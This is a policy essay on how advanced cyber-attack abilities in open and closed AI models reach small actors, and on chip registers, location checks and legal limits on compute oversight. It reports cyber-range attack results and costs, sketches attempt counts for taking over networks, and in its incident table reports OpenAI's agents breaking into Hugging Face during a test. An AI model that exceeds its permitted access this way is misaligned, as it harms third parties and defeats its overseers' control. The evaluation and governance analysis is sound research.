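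Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that openly available models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic sells closed models in competition with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but other testers also found a large improvement. The security firm Irregular had reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 could not complete any of the firm's multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In a similar but not identical test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10. The Straits Times adds that the US institute that includes CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

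The prediction came true for building attacks on known flaws, less than five months after Mythos Preview and near the early end of the predicted range, but the evidence is mixed for taking over a whole network. One success doesn't establish that the lag will stay the same, and the result depends on which version of Mythos Preview counts as the target.

### Cheap attempts and hard targets

Running these models costs very little. The testing company Vals had several models attack two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. An open DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 percent at $17 to $46. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the attacker had to move from one company's systems into another's. There, DeepSeek's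 model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's achieved 27.

At $3 per attempt, $1 million would pay for more than 300,000 attempts. If Kimi K3's true success rate on a network like The Last Ones is 1 in 10, then 22 runs would give a small actor a 90 percent chance of taking over at least one such network. That rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. Repeated attempts on one real network are also not independent, because a failed attempt may alert the owner and a model may get stuck at the same step each time. Attempts on many different companies are closer to independent, and the companies' losses add up, so a small actor's model most resembles a small deposit in this case.

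Open models may be as good as closed ones at some of the work involved. In November, A Security tested seven models on web applications in which it had planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any closed model in the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But the test left out Anthropic's models, and the magazine gives a result for only one named OpenAI model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding planted flaws is also easier than breaking into a network that nobody has deliberately weakened.

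AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) covers that harder task. The simulated company in this range has much stronger protection and no planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

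The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol matter more for small actors than its successes, because repeated runs did not make up for what the weaker model lacked, at least in the number AISI tried. Against a hard target, ten weaker models can't replace a stronger one, just as ten small training runs don't add up to a large one. A small actor therefore has to wait for a good enough open model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the same lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027, though this is a guess based on a short history.

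The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that an important Windows protection was off, and that a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for an attack. Most real companies also use cloud services that the range lacked. But a human steering the model, or a larger budget, could have improved the models' results.

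### Who was behind the known attacks

Real incidents give some idea of who directs models to do the things that tests show they can do. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cyber security services, highlights three serious cases from 2025 and 2026. Engadget briefly mentions another.

| Case | Who was behind it | How they had the model |
|---|---|---|
| Large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | As users of Anthropic's hosted model |
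| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own agents, during a test | Inside the developer |
| Attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country, August 2026 | Suspected Chinese actors | Not stated |
| Attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, late 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these is a confirmed case of a small actor using an open model. One of the world's largest AI developers was behind the agents in the Hugging Face case, and customer checks or limits on open models would not have stopped it. The espionage group was also a capable organisation, and it used a closed model that the model's developer was supposed to be monitoring. In both cases, the models ran on a company's own computers.

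Four cases are far too few to show that small actors are harmless. Booz Allen Hamilton chose its three to illustrate how far AI attacks have advanced, so it had little reason to include smaller crimes. Attacks that use hosted models are also much easier to recognise, because the company that hosts a model can record what each account asked for and connect an attack with the requests that produced it. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware leaves no such record with anyone else. The victim sees the break-in but may never learn whether a model was involved, or which one.

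Suppose there were 20 serious attacks with hosted models and 20 with open ones, and that investigators could identify the model in half of the hosted cases but only 5 percent of the open ones. The public would hear of about ten hosted cases and one open case. The chance of hearing of no open case at all would be

0.95^20 ≈ 36 percent

These detection rates are invented, but real ones probably differ in the same direction. An open model with GLM-5.3's abilities has also been available only since the end of August 2026, so there has been little time for someone to commit a crime with it and for others to discover and investigate that crime.

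### Whether a head start protects defenders

Large developers gain each new ability before small actors do, and can share it early with people who protect important software. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through the Project Glasswing programme. Fasano and colleagues say trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had similar models.

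Finding a flaw is only the beginning of removing it. The maker of the software has to write a fix, and each user has to install it. A head start protects a particular user from attacks on that flaw if

time to find + time to fix + time to install < head start

GLM-5.3's weights became available less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If defenders took one month to find a flaw and two to fix it, users had less than two months to install the fix. A browser that updates itself would easily meet that deadline, but an organisation might miss it if it tests every update by hand or runs software whose maker has closed down.

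Even when defenders find a flaw first, publishing the fix can make things worse for users who are slow to install it, because attackers can learn from the published details. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. According to Kumari, the model combined them into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

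There is some evidence that access to stronger models helps firms find software flaws faster. Mediafax reproduces a social media post summarising a study of 13 large American firms in Glasswing. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not take part, but the gain was only about 40 percent when compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have been improving faster anyway. Disclosing more flaws also does not necessarily mean that a firm suffered fewer attacks. Independent researchers who had been looking for flaws in these firms' products moved on to other companies' software, so those companies may have benefited too.

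The cyber ranges provide less evidence on this question than their results might suggest. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and Zero Energy had only automated protection. Neither tested an attacking model against a security team with an equally good model, which is the situation the head-start argument relies on. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the Zero Energy result did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team.

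A better defensive model is most useful where its work can be copied, as with maintained software. One good fix protects every user who installs it, and it stays in place after attackers acquire a similar model. The same is true to a lesser extent of monitoring a network for intruders, which each organisation has to do for itself. In both cases, defenders who have a closed model months before a comparable open one is released can permanently reduce what a small actor is able to do.

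Defenders cannot respond to biological harms as quickly as they can to software ones. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of others, which may take longer than the lead over small actors lasts. The trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence about how likely a beginner is to make something dangerous, not about how quickly anyone could respond. Its low success rates are reassuring about the models of 2025. If later models raised those rates substantially, having an even better model would help defenders much less than it does with software.

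Old systems in hospitals, factories and government offices present a similar problem. Nobody can easily update them, so a fix that takes a model minutes to write may never reach them. According to Engadget, the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result included taking such systems offline. An owner who can't do that gains little from a defender's head start, and an open model far weaker than GPT-6 Astra may be enough to attack the system.

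## How far down compute oversight would have to reach

If a government relied on monitoring hardware, it could catch someone running an open model on a gaming card only by monitoring the card itself. Other small actors need more equipment, or someone else's equipment, so a government can detect them without monitoring individual cards. How far down oversight has to reach therefore depends on which of the four routes the government wants to close.

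### Five levels of oversight

The few companies that design AI chips or own very large data centres are at the top, followed by the many that rent chips to customers. Universities, laboratories and small firms with a few servers of their own come next, and people with a computer at home are at the bottom. Each step down adds more owners, most of whom could do little harm with what they have.

The table shows what a government could catch by watching each level. The first entry in a column marks the highest level at which that route is visible, and a dash means the level reveals nothing new.

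| Level watched | Splitting a training run | Splitting purchases and accounts | Waiting for cheaper training | Running open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | – | Large orders through intermediaries | – | – |
| Large data centres | One company's run across several sites | – | – | – |
| Cloud providers | Rented parts of one run | Several accounts with one owner | Rented runs | Rented servers for large models |
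| Registered small clusters | Pooled runs on data-centre chips | Small stockpiles of chips | Runs on a developer's own chips | Large models on a user's own server |
| Personal devices | Pooled runs on gaming cards | – | Runs on gaming cards | Small models |

These are best cases, which assume that cloud companies know who controls each account and that thresholds fall as the compute needed falls. The last column leaves out the most effective measure against open models, controlling their release, because that applies to publishers rather than hardware. Once a model is public, a cloud company can see that a customer has rented an eight-chip server, but not whether the customer is using it to write software or to attack a hospital.

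Dean Ball, who argued in the Hyperdimensional newsletter in 2024 that distributed training could make compute thresholds ineffective, was right that pooled runs escape anyone who watches only large sites. A register of small clusters would do better. The organisers of Covenant-72B expected each participant to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s. By rated speed, a B200 counts as about 2.27 H100s, so each participant had at least

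8 × 2.27 ≈ 18 H100-equivalents

A register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, would have listed everyone who met that requirement. But seven B200s equal 15.9 H100-equivalents, so each participant could have stayed off the register by leaving out one chip. Some groups could afford to try this, since Rahman estimates that a dispersed run at the treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit would cost under $2 million.

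### Who a register of small clusters would reach

At $25,000 to $40,000 each, 16 H100s cost between $400,000 and $640,000. Small firms, university departments and laboratories spend that much on equipment, but households don't. A gaming card that does 10^14 useful FLOP per second is a quarter as fast as an H100, so 64 of them would equal 16 H100s. If a regulator counted gaming cards this way, an internet café with 65 good gaming computers might have to register, while a family with two would be far below the threshold.

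To enforce a limit of 16 chips, however, the regulator has to know about smaller purchases. Two buyers with ten chips each are under the limit, but a shared address would suggest that they may be evading it together. Sellers would therefore have to record sales of even one or two chips, much as some banks record small cash transactions. This would be only modestly intrusive, because a company that sells a $31,000 chip usually knows the buyer's name already. Second-hand sales between strangers would be harder to track.

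A register at this level helps against training only while a dangerous model needs a larger cluster. Running for a year, 16 H100s do about 2×10^23 FLOP and one gaming card does about 3.2×10^21. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. The formula for a small actor's wait then gives the time until each could train it within a year:

| Hardware | g = 1.57 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
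|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 13.8 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| One gaming card | 23.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.5 years |

The calculation assumes that chips get no faster, which makes every figure too long. It also ignores memory limits, which makes the gaming card's figures too short, because a card with 32 gigabytes can train a model of only about 2 billion parameters with standard methods.

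Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing from governance and deal with its dangers by other means. The case for this is that it leaves nearly everyone alone, and that a small actor's whole budget today buys less than a hundredth of the computing in California's threshold. The main objection, based on the table, is that the exemption may become unsafe within a decade, or much sooner. Even then, monitoring small computers may not be the right replacement, because some of the other means, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA, work equally well whether the customer used a large model, a small one or none.

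### Registers and location checks

The most detailed public argument over chip registers concerns Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. Scott Alexander summarises it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would all register with a government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and it would have to be possible to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them.

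A register of this kind tracks a durable object from owner to owner, whereas a currency report records one transaction and doesn't track the banknotes afterwards. But an entry is only as reliable as the last inspection, since an owner can move chips without updating the paperwork. Location checks are meant to solve that problem.

The usual check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.005 milliseconds per kilometre and has to travel both ways. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is

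t / (2 × 0.005) = 100t kilometres

An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is nearly 2,000 km away. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster. But the owner could have another machine near the server answer for the chip, so the chip has to sign its answers with a secret key that no other machine holds.

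Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does something similar. It estimates a chip's position from operating data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The customer installs a read-only program that sends the data to a service that Nvidia runs, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. Fleet Intelligence can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, but only on the two newest generations of chip, which do not include the H100.

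The tool was originally voluntary. Nvidia then reportedly required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at all specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips but hasn't said when the new requirement starts.

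A location check reveals a chip's identity and approximate position, but little about its owner. TecnoAndroid notes that knowing where a chip is doesn't establish who is using it, because customers can rent its computing power from another country. A register adds the name of the owner or main user. Neither shows what the chip is calculating, so both are much better for finding smuggled hardware than for finding a dangerous project on a lawfully owned server.

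### The Chip Security Act

US legislators want to make such checks compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The bill responds to smuggling into China by large buyers and is not aimed at small actors.

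The Senate version introduced in the US Congress in 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. Later drafts are slower and more flexible. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June 2026, allows a year and accepts inspections or sworn accounts from reliable companies instead of electronic checks. It would let the department keep a record of the location and current end-user of each covered chip sent abroad. Anyone who designs, makes, sells, ships or guards the chips could have to supply information for that record.

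Several exclusions keep ordinary people out of the record. The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, and the department doesn't have to require checks on exports of chips that weren't designed or marketed for AI data centres. The text also doesn't direct the department to require hardware changes or a switch that could disable a chip. But the duty applies to each exported chip, with no minimum cluster size, so the record could include a foreign laboratory with a single covered chip but would not include an American start-up with 500.

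Critics say the bill's tracking mandates may be infeasible and could create security risks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that under the Senate version, makers would sell the same trackable chips in the United States. Attackers who found a flaw in the tracking system might then locate or disable chips in sensitive American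 networks.

Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it calls for "periodic" inspections, which owners might foresee in time to move the evidence. Inspections therefore have to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear monitoring. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this objection doesn't require it.

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act. The Trump administration had discussed this and two related chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Pressure grew during an uproar over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for suspected chip diversion. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to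 its trade blacklist on 23 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last legislator whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed to put the Act into the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the bills had changed little. Negotiators had not published the text and Congress had not passed it, though Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century. If the one-year deadline survives and the president signs the package in late December, the checks would become compulsory by the end of 2027.

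### What the Constitution lets providers report

A location record for exported chips raises fewer constitutional problems than a duty on American cloud companies to examine their customers' work. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that the government can probably demand to know how much computing a customer used, but probably not what the customer was computing.

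The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but under a long-standing doctrine it doesn't protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to bank records in 1976. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it found no protection for the phone numbers a person had dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects the doctrine to apply to usage logs and the amount of compute purchased as well.

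Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data so that even the provider can't read it. Many commentators compare this to locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, arguing that encryption resembles writing in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment never protected. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the matter, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it declined to treat mobile phone location records as information that people had simply volunteered.

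The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it matters who searches. Federal law requires online companies to report images of child abuse that they find, but doesn't require them to look. Several appeals courts have therefore held that companies that choose to look are not acting for the government. By the same reasoning, a duty to report large training runs that a provider already knows about would probably survive a constitutional challenge. A duty to search customers' models and data might turn the provider into a government agent, whose searches would have to meet the amendment's requirements.

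Providers could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let the government require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A statement that a customer used 10^25 FLOP in March easily meets that standard, but a judgement that a customer's model could help criminals may not, because providers would have to guess. Lu thinks that forcing a company to write software to break its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Apple resisted such an order in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a shooter's iPhone, but the FBI found another way to unlock it before the courts had fully resolved the dispute.

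These are a law student's predictions, and no court has ruled on a compute-monitoring law. If they are right, the method that Seferis and Fist propose for detecting divided runs would be permitted, because it uses only quantities such as total operations and traffic between machines. Catching someone who misuses an open model on a rented server would mean reading the customer's work, which probably would not be permitted. Home computers have even stronger protection. The Supreme Court has required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and in 2001 it treated even measuring the heat that escapes from a house as a search.

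Lu recommends that governments collect only objective usage data, but concedes that this makes oversight less useful because the figures that are easiest to collect may be poor measures of danger. Chips that measured and reported their own computing could provide more detail without exposing the customer's data. They would not hide the customer's identity, though, and a small customer might care more about hiding its identity than its data.

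### Whether chip rules amount to surveillance

Alexander rejects critics' claim that Plan A is Orwellian, arguing that governments have regulated dangerous products through their supply chains for decades without becoming dictatorships. His main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies register and accept inspections. Most people never notice these controls, and a month's supply still costs $14. He expects chip rules to turn an industry with about average regulation into one of the most heavily regulated in America, and to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

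He also thinks the plan can leave phones and laptops alone. By its estimate, training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly. At present growth rates, production of consumer hardware would reach about twice its current level in the mid-2030s. If it seemed likely to reach that level, governments could limit and trade production rights, or have makers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. Buyers would pay at most a tax and wouldn't need a licence.

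The comparison with medicines is less reassuring than he suggests. By his own account, pharmacies enter each sale to a patient in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The system therefore keeps records on individuals, most of whom have done nothing wrong, as well as regulating factories and pharmacies. Plan A proposes no equivalent for people who buy computers, but the example shows that oversight of a supply chain can extend to its customers. His estimate for ordinary devices is also about frontier models, whereas a capability that stays dangerous as the compute needed to train it falls would need a shrinking share of the world's hardware.

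Astral Codex Ten also concedes that the plan would stop the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander counts this as a real loss of freedom, though nobody would search computers for existing models. The plan would instead make companies publish their research, so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban and forget the part that spreads power.

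He also argues that people already live with closer monitoring than anything in the plan. In February 2026, a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to warn the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. The case doesn't justify further monitoring, but it does show that some companies were already reading individuals' conversations for reasons unrelated to compute thresholds or evasion of them.

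### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, so that regulators don't have to keep lowering their limits. Suppose such restrictions slowed the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability from threefold to 1.5-fold. It would then take about 15 years, instead of 5.7, before 16 H100s could train a model within a year that matches one trained with 10^26 FLOP today. For one gaming card, it would take about 26 years instead of 9.4.

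People who expect compute controls to end in mass surveillance doubt that governments could hold back progress for so long. Chips and methods both improve, and one breakthrough could undo years of restraint. Training also doesn't have to fit on a laptop to escape notice, since a cluster a few hundred times as powerful as one might still look like an animation studio's equipment.

Their opponents reply that governments would foresee the problem and could act on its causes. They could stop chips from improving, halt the most sensitive research, or require expensive chips to run only approved software, as phones and games consoles already do. Owners would lose some freedom to program their chips, but nobody would have to watch what they did. The comparison with phones is imperfect because companies chose those restrictions and customers can buy an unrestricted computer instead. A legal rule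 for all fast chips would also affect film-makers, engineers and scientists who have no interest in AI.

The University of Chicago review found that the biggest past advances needed large experiments. If that remains true, a government could slow progress mainly by controlling large data centres and the budgets of a few companies. But useful work on efficiency can be very cheap. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP each, which takes one H100 about seven hours and costs about $19 in rent. A researcher working at that scale would not show up in any hardware register, so a ban on such work would have to rely on watching what people wrote, published or told their colleagues.

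A ban on publication is therefore oversight of individuals, though it would cover far fewer people than monitoring home computers would. It would apply to specialists because of what they know, whether or not they own any hardware. Nuclear controls suggest a narrower approach. Physicists can openly publish research on lasers that might one day make uranium enrichment cheaper, and the authorities become interested when someone develops an enrichment system. A similar AI rule would leave most computer science alone and restrict only methods that directly made large models cheaper to train. But a general improvement in mathematics or programming can also make them cheaper to train, without anyone intending it.

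American governments have tried to restrict technical knowledge before. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that federal officials imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A ban on efficiency research would resemble the first draft, because it would apply to authors with no harmful purpose.

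Plan A and the proposed treaty conflict on this point. Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, to keep a few of them from gaining too much power. The published research would also help small actors train models with less compute, so limits on ordinary hardware might become necessary sooner. The treaty would slow the spread of efficient methods but give some authority a say in what researchers may study.

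### Resilience instead of a single barrier

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan favour relying much less on controlling access. They call non-proliferation brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. Nuclear controls could concentrate on enriched uranium, but AI development has no equivalent bottleneck, and competitors match the leaders within months. They predict that each failure would create pressure for stronger measures, from licences for new models to control over what researchers may publish. Anyone who proposes access controls should therefore say in advance how far they would extend them.

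They treat an intervention as extraordinary to the degree that it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They describe existing chip export controls as modest. A domestic register of small clusters would meet the first two criteria, since it would aim to prevent future harm and most of the people on it would be innocent. It would not meet the third if a legislature passed it after debate. An emergency order banning efficiency research could meet all three.

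Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In computing, this means paying researchers to report flaws, installing fixes faster, and helping schools, hospitals and power companies test their own defences. For years, anyone has been able to freely obtain software that finds flaws faster than a person can, and defenders have made it one of their main tools. In biology, resilience means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures protect against attackers regardless of who they are or how they obtained a model, so they don't weaken when training gets cheaper.

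Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs sustained work by many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record at this. Some of their measures also involve checks on individuals, since a company that screens DNA orders has to consider who is buying. But the company checks only people who order DNA, a far smaller group than everyone with a graphics card, and it checks them at a step much closer to the harm.

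### When only watching individuals would be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes circumstances in which neither resilience nor supply-chain controls would save a society. He imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Some people would use it, whatever the law said afterwards. If N people have such a capability and each has an independent chance q of using it, the chance that nobody does is

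(1 − q)^N

If q, the chance that any one capable person acts, is one in a million, there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody in a group of 1,000 capable people acts. With 10 million capable people, that chance falls to about 0.005 percent. Persuasion and punishment can reduce q, but even a tenfold reduction would raise the chance that none of the 10 million acts to only 37 percent.

Bostrom's argument for watching everyone applies when one person or a small group can cause mass destruction, the means are so common that nobody can withhold them, and no defence works in time. The authorities would then have to detect preparations and intervene before the act. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant stay in power.

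No AI model that fits on a gaming graphics card is known to meet those conditions. Nearly all the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed the core laboratory tasks, and attacks on computer networks, however damaging, leave people able to repair the networks. If a small model gave its users such a capability, compute oversight would have to reach personal devices, and it would still miss anyone who had learned the method from someone else. If the harm required a physical ingredient, such as synthetic DNA, controlling that ingredient would catch more of the people trying to cause harm and require monitoring far fewer others.
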